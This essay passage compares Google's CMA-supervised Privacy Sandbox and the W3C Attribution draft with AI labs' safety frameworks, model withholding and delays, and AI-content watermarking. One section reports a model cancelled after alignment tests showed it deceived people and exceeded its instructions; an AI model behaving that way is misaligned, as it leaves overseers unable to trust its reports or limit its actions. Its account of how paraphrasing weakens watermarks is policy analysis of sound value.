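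Neither chair represents a browser maker. Zucker-Scharff works for the *Washington Post*, which sells advertising, and Sean Turner is an independent expert. Only group members can attend meetings, but anyone can read the minutes and comment on the drafts. The community group that developed the early ideas is broader. The W3C's *Private Advertising Technology Community Group* lists participants from Procter & Gamble, the World Federation of Advertisers and several advertising technology companies.

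These are good answers to the charge that smaller companies have no voice, but browser makers still have a veto, because a specification that no browser implements has no effect. Changing the membership or the chairs would not remove that veto, so an advertising company that wanted to limit what Google did with Chrome needed a body with legal power over Google.

### The promises Google made to the CMA

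The CMA opened its investigation on 7 January 2021. Google sent a first draft of its promises that March, and the CMA accepted the final version on 11 February 2022 after two public consultations. The CMA was concerned that Google might favour itself, and also that Google's announcements had left publishers and advertising companies unsure what would replace the cookies.

Under the CMA's *Google Commitments Offer* (2022), Google had to design the features with regard to privacy, competition, the effects on publishers and advertisers, user experience, and technical difficulty and cost. It had to publish its timetable and a procedure for consulting the industry. It also had to consider "reasonable views and suggestions" from publishers, advertisers and advertising technology companies, including those raised at the W3C.

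Google also said it intended to take its proposals to W3C groups "when appropriate". That wording let Google decide when to do so and did not commit it to waiting for a W3C standard before shipping anything.

The terms on testing were stricter. Google had to test the features individually, then together before giving notice that it would remove the cookies. It had to involve the CMA in designing the tests, share the results, and publish the important ones with enough detail about the method for other companies to judge their relevance. If Google and the CMA could not agree on how to run a test, the CMA could name its preferred parameters. If Google did not accept them within 20 working days, the CMA could consider reopening its investigation.

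Google also had to give the CMA at least 60 days' notice before removing third-party cookies, and the CMA could extend this to 120 days. If concerns about competition remained when the period ended, the CMA could resume its investigation and impose temporary measures. The notice requirement applied only to removing cookies, so Google could turn on Topics without waiting. When Google restricted cookies for 1% of Chrome users in January 2024, the CMA treated this as a test, not the start of removal. Google abandoned the removal before giving notice.

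Google promised not to design or run the features in ways that favoured its own advertising business. It also promised to stop using people's Chrome browsing history to target or measure advertisements once the cookies were gone. Google had to pay for a monitoring trustee to check that it kept these promises, and the CMA (2022) approved the trustee on 23 March 2022.

The trustee reviewed logs showing who at Google had access to certain data, and records of how Google had applied the five criteria to important design decisions. The TAG had no comparable access and relied largely on what Google chose to publish or explain. The CMA, not the trustee, supervised Google's promises on consultation and testing.

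Google reported to the CMA every quarter, within three working days of the quarter's end. In each report, Google had to explain how it had dealt with comments from the CMA and the industry, and include a statement of compliance signed by the chief executive or a delegate. The CMA also published its own updates, and in January 2023 it wrote that it was following the discussions at the W3C and that Google had to respond to substantive concerns raised there (CMA, 2023). The CMA could therefore question Google about an objection that Google could have ignored at the W3C.

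### The release in October 2025

Google's promises to the CMA were supposed to last six years. Google asked to be released from them on 7 May 2025, two weeks after it dropped its plan to show users a prompt about third-party cookies. All 15 organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation opposed the request. Several pointed out that Google had not promised to keep the cookies and could change its mind once oversight ended.

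The CMA answered that its concerns had depended on Google's plan to remove the cookies, which Google had dropped. It did not have to prove that the concerns could never return. It relied on Google's written statement that it had "no plans" for material changes to the cookie settings, and noted that it could fine a company for giving it false information. One respondent, a publisher, suggested thresholds that would bring the promises back into force, but the CMA said there was no legal mechanism for this. A new investigation would have to start from the facts at that time.

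On 17 October 2025 the CMA released Google from its commitments, after three years and eight months. Rosewell called this "a victory for the Open Web" and spoke of his group's part in the "fight against Privacy Sandbox", according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*. The CMA had set out to make the replacement for cookies fair to Google's rivals, but at least one of the original complainants was glad to see no replacement.

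### Did the oversight delay privacy?

The CMA believes the promises made Google engage with the industry and kept it from designing the features in its own favour. Nobody can test this, because there is no version of the Privacy Sandbox developed without oversight to compare. But companies gained a way to raise concerns anonymously through the CMA, and Google had to account for its answers.

The oversight also produced evidence the W3C could not have demanded. After reviewing the tests, the CMA concluded that publishers would earn materially less with the Privacy Sandbox features in their current form than with third-party cookies. The studies of adoption had not measured income. The finding suggests that advertising companies had reasons to hesitate beyond their doubts about Google's deadline, although it doesn't show how much of the gap better versions might have closed.

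However, oversight may have delayed the removal of cookies, leaving Chrome's users exposed for longer. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, was unhappy when Google decided to keep the cookies, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month*. But its complaint was about Google's decision and is not evidence that the CMA caused that decision.

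The waiting period can explain very little of the delay. It could last at most four months and never began, and Google had already moved the date from 2022 to the second half of 2024. The need to satisfy the CMA may have mattered more, because it had no time limit and Google risked a new investigation if it went ahead without doing so. This plausibly caused some delay, but the public record does not show how much.

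A less prominent part of the agreement offers firmer evidence that it harmed privacy. Google promised the CMA not to enforce the Privacy Budget, its proposed limit on identifying information, before it removed third-party cookies. It also promised to let publishers and advertising companies make unlimited requests for browser details through User-Agent Client Hints until then.

These terms protected Google's rivals from losing information while Google prepared to remove their cookies, but they also protected data that trackers use for fingerprinting. In its release decision, the CMA said the actual reduction in available information had been "limited or non-existent". It counted this as a reason not to worry about competition, but it also meant that Chrome had withheld little information about users.

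Google may have had other reasons to abandon the Privacy Budget, so the CMA may not be solely responsible. But the promise shows why it is difficult to give a competition authority the main say over a privacy programme. Although the CMA consulted the privacy regulator and included privacy in its criteria, the agreement's stated purpose was to address competition concerns. The CMA's powers were well suited to stopping Google from removing cookies unfairly, but they did not impose a deadline for removing them.

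### The second attempt: a shared Attribution standard

The W3C's advertising group is now working on a feature called Attribution, which measures whether advertisements lead to sales. The W3C's *First Public Working Draft* introduced it in 2025 under the name Privacy-Preserving Attribution. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla have contributed, according to Digiday.

The latest version in the W3C's list of drafts, the W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), would handle the woman who buys the walking boots like this:

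1. The newspaper's page shows an advertisement for the boots and asks her browser to save a record of it.
2. When she buys the boots, the shop's page asks the browser for a report. The browser looks for matching records and encrypts the result.
3. The shop always receives a valid report, even if the browser found no advertisement, so the report by itself tells the shop nothing about what she saw.
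4. The shop sends a large batch of reports to an aggregation service, which checks that it has enough of them and has not already counted them.
5. The service adds up the reports, mixes in random noise and returns only the totals, such as the number of sales linked to advertisements on each newspaper's site.

The browser also limits how much its user's data can contribute to any one site's totals. She can turn the feature off without the shop knowing, because her browser can keep sending reports that look normal.

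Google's Attribution Reporting offered totals, but it could also send reports that linked a single ad view or click to a small amount of information about a later purchase. The browser sometimes gave a random answer in these reports to protect the user. The W3C draft offers only totals, which makes it harder to learn about one person but gives advertisers less detail.

Adding noise once to a total also does less damage to the result than adding it to every report. Suppose a shop collects 10,000 reports, of which 200 record a sale linked to the newspaper, and that protecting one person requires noise with a typical size of 10. If the service adds noise once, the shop gets an answer of about 200, give or take 10. If every browser adds its own noise, the errors partly cancel out but still grow with the square root of the number of reports:

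typical error = 10 × √10,000 = 1,000

With an error that large, the shop could not detect 200 sales. The figures are illustrative, but they show why the draft's editors want many people to take part and the noise to be added at the end.

This approach requires trust in the aggregation service. Zucker-Scharff told Digiday that the design uses multi-party computation, which splits a calculation between organisations so that no single one can read a person's data. Each browser maker would decide which services to trust, much as it now decides which companies may issue website certificates. The draft leaves the selection rules to others, so browser makers could agree on the feature but disagree about who may run the aggregation service.

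Progress has been slower than planned. Under its charter, the group expected to complete the specification in the third quarter of 2025. Zucker-Scharff (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the specification was being prepared to advance, and a wider review began that summer. On 10 September 2026, the specification was still a Working Draft, the stage before Candidate Recommendation. The charter was due to end on 30 November, and the group had not planned to go beyond Candidate Recommendation by then.

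Google has proposed a prototype for Chrome. In Chromium's *Intent to Prototype*, Rick Byers, one of the people who approved Topics, welcomed the cooperation between the major browser makers. This is a much better start than Topics had, but a prototype does not commit Google to a launch.

The draft also has critics. Don Marti, a former participant in the community group, told Digiday that it would reward companies for showing advertisements to people who were about to buy anyway. He expects this to favour search engines, social networks and app stores over news sites, and to encourage companies to collect more data to find such people. Angelina Eng, formerly of the advertising trade body IAB, said most marketers would prefer raw data they could analyse in their own way. She wanted more marketers and publishers and fewer engineers involved.

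The editors accept part of Marti's argument. In their draft, they warn that crediting an advertisement with a sale that would have happened anyway misrepresents its effect, and they recommend comparing people who saw the advertisement with similar people who did not. But they also acknowledge that the web has no way to keep people in the same comparison group across sites. Eng's request is harder to meet because the design is supposed to prevent advertisers from seeing raw records of what individuals saw and bought.

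The draft is unusually direct about what users get in return. It says the benefit is indirect, since better measurement may help pay for the sites they visit, and acknowledges that some people will not welcome the feature. In the Topics dispute, Mozilla had objected that Google treated this exchange of privacy for advertising as a given. Engineers from Mozilla and Google have now written an argument for the exchange, which others can reject.

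Agreement between browser makers would not change AdCo's position in Chrome, where it can still use the cookie K7F42 to learn that the woman who saw the advertisement bought the boots. It has no such cookie in Safari and Firefox, so if Apple and Mozilla shipped the new feature, AdCo could use it to learn something it cannot easily learn now. Both companies had worked on early versions of the idea, but the request for a TAG review, in the W3C's *WG New Spec*, listed no formal position from either.

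## What follows when an AI lab adopts a safety rule that needs nobody else?

An AI lab can apply a safety rule to its own models without anyone's agreement, much as Apple could block cookies in Safari. Since 2023 the leading labs have published rules for dangerous capabilities, withheld models from the public and postponed training. Competitors soon copied the published rules, and legislators in California and the European Union later built on them. But a lab can also loosen its rules without anyone's agreement. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that a pause by one company might only leave less careful ones in the lead.

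### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework, a lab's document setting out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. No standard for such a document existed. Anthropic took advice from ARC Evals (now METR), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

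Anthropic defined levels of capability and matched each with a set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. If tests showed that a new model could guide a biology student through making a weapon, for example, Anthropic would need the ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block such requests and security against theft of the model. Under a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it normally could not store such a model until it had those protections.

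The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition, lists most of what the company has since dropped or loosened. The main changes are these:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three, and replaced fixed test settings with general requirements | Frequent testing left too little time for better testing, and fixed methods went out of date |
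| March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the likeliest route to harm |
| February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors | The overall risk depends on every developer |
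| July 2026 | Limited the fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some details were too sensitive to share across a growing company |

Some of these changes are routine updates. A rule that specifies how to test a model can be obsolete within a year, and Anthropic would have tested its models less well by keeping it. The May 2025 change is harder to defend because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic's technical argument for the change may well be right, but a company that narrows a standard just before having to meet it invites the suspicion that it could not have met the old one.

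Anthropic also tightened the policy in places. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### Why the promise came to depend on competitors

In its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It called the industry-wide measures recommendations and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under the old policy, Anthropic had aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that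 this had not yet happened.

An AI lab's safety rule differs from Safari's cookie blocking in two ways. Apple's cookie blocking protects Safari users whatever Chrome does, but a filter on Claude protects the public less if a would-be attacker can get the same help from another company's model. Apple's decision also mostly hurt advertisers, whereas a lab that pauses loses its own customers and its own lead. So even a safety rule that a lab can adopt alone can be hard to sustain without other labs' cooperation.

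Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with what it calls a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor near that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic originally feared, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

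The case for the new version is that a promise the company did not expect to keep was worth little. The case against it is that conditional promises let each lab wait for the others. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, often with little information about what its competitors are doing.

The definition of "highly capable" shows how much can depend on that judgement. The model has to cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the work, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have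 been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

METR may have used a different baseline, so its estimate does not prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the central figure is close to it. Anthropic had rewritten the threshold in April and again in July because it was hard to define. Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown from other causes. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report it has heavily redacted.

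### Copies and laws

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar documents. These frameworks didn't have to work together, so each lab could choose its own thresholds and vocabulary.

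Before Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both copied the idea of a framework without binding themselves to keep theirs under competition. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

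In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how hiring can spread such practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, warns in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which could mislead its rivals about what attracts people. He also considers Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate", so copying it would not be enough.

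Legislators gave the frameworks more force. GovAI identifies them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework, follow it and share it with the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused.

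California's law, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This resembles what happened with Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that several states enforce although it is still a draft. But legislators decided what a business must do when it receives that signal. California's AI law mostly requires a lab to have rules and follow them, and lets the lab decide how strict they are. A lab can therefore weaken its framework without breaking the law, provided it explains the change. Anthropic also addresses the California requirements in a separate compliance document, so the state cannot necessarily enforce a promise made in the RSP.

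Amodei now wants legislation to require more, including testing by government agencies or licensed auditors. He would let states go further than a federal law in most areas, and would keep AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had complied with that law.

### Restricting who can use a model

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. OpenAI had released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse, but labs had no standard for deciding when to withhold a model or whom to trust with it.

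The restriction seems to have been more cautious than Anthropic's framework required. None of the thresholds in the current RSP is specifically about hacking, and the changelog doesn't list the removal of one since the February rewrite. Outsiders had no published rule for judging when Anthropic should lift the restriction.

This kind of restriction works best while the lab is ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If competitors stayed on the trend, defenders had about seven months before attackers could get similar skills elsewhere. That time was only useful if the chosen organisations used it to repair their systems, which Anthropic could not do for them.

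Anthropic itself opened access to a model of the same class after about two months. It launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic was now restricting how the model could be used instead of limiting who had access.

That let far more people benefit from the model, but it made safety depend on recognising dangerous requests. This is difficult in computer security, where a company testing its own network and a thief breaking into it may ask for the same thing. If the filter is too strict, the company gets a poorer answer than it needs, and if it is too loose, the thief gets the stronger model. A false alarm does less harm, though, when the request goes to a weaker model than when it is refused.

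By the end of November, Anthropic had become more restrictive again. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Existing models remained available. A lab can tighten such a measure as quickly as it loosened it, which a browser maker with thousands of dependent websites often cannot do.

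### Cancelling and postponing models

According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that safety was the reason. The model had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It deceived people more than earlier models did and was more inclined to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task.

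Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for cancelling the model but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide. OpenAI ran the tests, chose the standard and decided that the model had failed. Another company might have released a model with the same results, because no outside rule defined how much deception was too much. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation delayed the company by only weeks.

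On 30 November Amodei announced a delay at an earlier stage, saying Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

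Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher.

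The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can still improve their methods and run smaller experiments, with help from the models they already have. When the large training run starts in January, it can use everything they have learned since November. The main loss is the extra help that researchers would have had if the new model had arrived six weeks earlier. Suppose that it would have made their work 6% faster:

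research lost = 42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

The 6% is illustrative and doesn't come from the AI Futures Project, whose model is much more detailed. But it shows how a six-week delay can shrink to a few days. If the research had stopped too, the delay would have been nearly the full six weeks.

Even if the estimate is right, it covers only part of the delay's purpose. Six weeks might be enough to close a serious security gap, which would be worthwhile even if the delay barely changed when dangerous capabilities arrived. The estimate is a strong objection to calling the delay a slowdown of AI, but a weaker one to Anthropic's stated purpose.

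### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He proposed that legislation impose a longer wait on every frontier lab, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

This targets the use of a new model to help build the next one, a step that the training delay mostly does not affect. It applies again with each new model. Both sets of forecasts in the table assume that the wait stays in force as AI automates more of the research.

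| Wait | Milestone | Estimated delay | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
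| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. Much like Lifland, they say the effect is modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these figures are forecasts of unprecedented events, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are.

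Olle Häggström, a critic of the labs, made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that six more generations of Claude would lead to a system nobody could stop, and that no progress at all would happen during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, which he considered hopelessly inadequate. He objected most to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait alone. That July, employees of AI companies described the obstacle in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, which said that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself.

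It is also hard to check whether a lab is following such a rule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. That offers some protection, but it depends on an employee taking a personal risk.

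Earlier in November, a contributor called annawang publicly proposed a better answer in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). The lab would send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would then know which version the lab had registered and when its waiting period began. Somebody would still have to check that the lab did not use the model early. This might be possible for the outside evaluators that Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with, who have access similar to an employee's.

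### Changing a promise and removing a browser feature

Both Google and Anthropic changed their plans after others had begun to rely on what they had released. Google's handling of Topics is a useful comparison because Chromium has a routine for removing features.

| | Removing Topics from Chrome | Replacing Anthropic's promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | About ten months from the announcement to the planned removal | Anthropic dates the change to the day it released the new version |
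| Evidence | Figures for use and an assessment of what might break | A written explanation, followed by regular risk reports |
| Who could object | Anyone could comment in public, and Chromium's approvers could refuse | The board had to approve the change, in consultation with the Trust |
| What others had built on it | Advertising scripts on about 13% of page loads | Other labs' frameworks, and laws that draw on them |

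Under its current rule, Anthropic must publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. Google had the final say over Chrome in practice, as Anthropic's board does over the RSP, but outsiders could see the request to remove Topics and respond before Google deleted the code.

Anthropic's records are good in some respects. Its website keeps old versions of the policy, with marked-up comparisons for the recent ones, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on what changed since the previous report. The company also archives completed and altered safety goals. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, readers can compare the original wording of a goal for testing its filters with the company's account of how it met that goal in October 2026, almost three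 months early. However, the changelog entry for the largest policy revision, made in February, is just two sentences and a link.

The more basic difference is that nobody can count the people made safer by a lab's promise to pause. Chrome, by contrast, counts how many pages call Topics, and a developer whose site depends on it can see an error when Chrome removes it. If a lab drops its promise, nothing stops working, and any harm may come years later or not at all. The lab therefore has fewer warnings that it is removing something important, and critics have less evidence to use in opposing the change.

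That is a reason to give more notice when weakening a promise than when retiring a feature. A lab could publish any plan to loosen its rules a month ahead and answer objections, while still tightening them at once when it finds a danger. California's 30-day rule does not ensure this notice, because it lets the developer explain a change after making it.

Some Anthropic employees relied on the promise. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for a particular responsible practice. They took their jobs under the old policy, so the new one can only inform their decision about whether to stay.

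## What follows when an AI safety mechanism works only if others adopt it?

Since 2023 AI companies have tried several mechanisms that depend on others, as Google's Protected Audience did, with uneven results. Rival labs adopted the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to outside tools, within months because it saved them work. Several image generators mark their output, but social networks often don't show the mark. OpenAI withdrew its detector for AI-written text after less than six months. In October 2026 four companies promised to honour a common signal from websites that do not want AI models trained on their pages.

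### How a watermark hides in text

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hid a pattern in those draws:

1. A secret function turns the preceding tokens into a random number.
2. That number decides which part of the vocabulary counts as "green" for this one step.
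3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token as usual.

Suppose a model is describing walking boots and finds "sturdy" and "tough" equally likely, but only "sturdy" is green. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of "sturdy" by e², or about 7.4, so the model picks it 88% of the time instead of 50%. No reader would notice anything odd about the word. But a detector that knows the secret function can repeat the colouring for a whole passage and count the green tokens. It then compares the count with what chance would produce:

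z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. z measures how far G is above the number expected by chance. Researchers still use this test, for example in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026).

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A marked passage might contain 140:

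z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7

Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 100 million passages. But the test needs a fairly long text. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same but z is only 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked passages would score at least that high.

The watermark also depends on text where more than one next token is plausible. If the model gives a token a 99% probability and that token is not green, the model is still at least 93% likely to choose it after the green tokens get their bonus. Computer code and lists of facts therefore carry a weaker watermark than essays do.

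Rewriting also weakens the watermark. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that after people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise it, with false alarms held to one in 100,000. Detection at that length suits long essays but not social media posts.

A more basic limit is that detecting a watermark requires the secret used to create it. Publishing the secret makes the watermark easier to forge or remove, but if the company keeps it, everyone else has to ask the company to check text for them. A teacher with a suspicious essay might have to consult a separate detector for each AI company, and none would identify text from a freely downloadable model without a watermark.

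### SynthID and signed records

Google DeepMind's SynthID, a watermarking system for several kinds of content, began with images in August 2023. One neural network makes small changes to an image's pixels, and another looks for them. For text, the model draws several candidate tokens and puts them through a knockout tournament, in which a secret function scores each candidate and the higher score wins. In *Nature* in October 2024, Google reported that users rated marked and unmarked responses about equally in a trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses.

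Google released the code for the text version that month. In 2025 it opened a detector to selected testers and then let anyone check an image in the Gemini app. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to use SynthID on videos from its Cosmos models. SynthID is of some use to Google even if nobody else adopts it, because Google can recognise its own output when it collects training data, but the public benefits only when somebody checks for the watermark.

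The other approach attaches a signed record to the file. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to write a common format for such records, which it markets as Content Credentials. When an image generator makes a picture, its software records which tool made it, calculates a hash of the picture and signs both with a private key. A browser or a social network can then verify the signature and check whether the picture still matches the hash.

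Anyone with the right software can check such a record without asking the company that made the picture, which is a big advantage over a secret watermark. But the record is attached to the file as extra data, so it is lost if a website strips that data or a user takes a screenshot. A picture without a record could be a genuine photograph or a fake whose record someone removed. C2PA therefore allows a watermark as a backup, which software can use to look up a missing record.

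### Marks that platforms do not show

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, attaches Content Credentials to its videos. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* made a video with Sora and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign of its origin, and only in the description, where few would see it. The same month Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts.

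Both tests were small, and the platforms may have improved since. But Google and Meta, which own several of the largest platforms, had already joined C2PA's steering committee. Membership evidently did not ensure that a company's products displayed the records. Similarly, most companies that enrolled in the Privacy Sandbox never called its features on popular sites.

A platform gains little from showing an AI label, which may make a popular video less appealing and is embarrassing when wrong. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" on real photographs they had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Viewers would benefit most from labels, but they do not decide what the platform displays.

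The European Union has tried to supply the missing incentive. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. It also requires organisations that use such systems to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

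The Act does not specify a technique, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice. The first draft, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (European Commission, 2025), came from two working groups, one on marking and detection and the other on disclosure. The final version followed on 10 June 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the code is voluntary and helps companies meet duties that apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market extra time to add marks. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026).

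This gives AI companies a strong reason to attach marks, but it does not directly require a social network to keep or show them. The EU's Digital Services Act can push the largest platforms towards doing so, and a California law, AB 853, goes further. As signed in October 2025, it requires large platforms from January 2027 to check for provenance records that follow a recognised standard, show users what they find and stop knowingly removing the records. If the state enforces it, C2PA will be backed by a rule that binds intermediaries, which Protected Audience never had. Neither law will do much about people who run a downloaded model on their own computer and remove the watermark.

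### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

A classifier tries to recognise AI-written text without relying on a mark in it. OpenAI released one on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, while schools were worrying about cheating. The classifier was a language model trained on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI. The AI texts came from several companies' models, so those companies did not have to cooperate, but teachers and other users still had to treat the results with caution.

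In tests on a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). Suppose a school had checked 100 essays with the same error rates, and students had used AI for 20 of them:

AI essays flagged = 20 × 0.26 ≈ 5

honest essays flagged = 80 × 0.09 ≈ 7

More than half of the accused students would have been innocent, and 15 of the 20 who used AI would have gone undetected. Real essays might have produced different rates, but a teacher had no easy way to find out.

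OpenAI disclosed these problems, warning that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and worse in languages other than English. Fortune (2023) reported on launch day that Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, had told reporters the tool "will be wrong sometimes". OpenAI said it wanted feedback on whether such an imperfect tool was useful. On 20 July it withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy.

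OpenAI withdrew the tool quickly, and this disrupted little because few people had built anything on it. But the withdrawal did not undo any false accusations made during the months it was available. OpenAI could have collected the same feedback from a few hundred volunteer teachers, in a test more like one of Chrome's origin trials than a public release.

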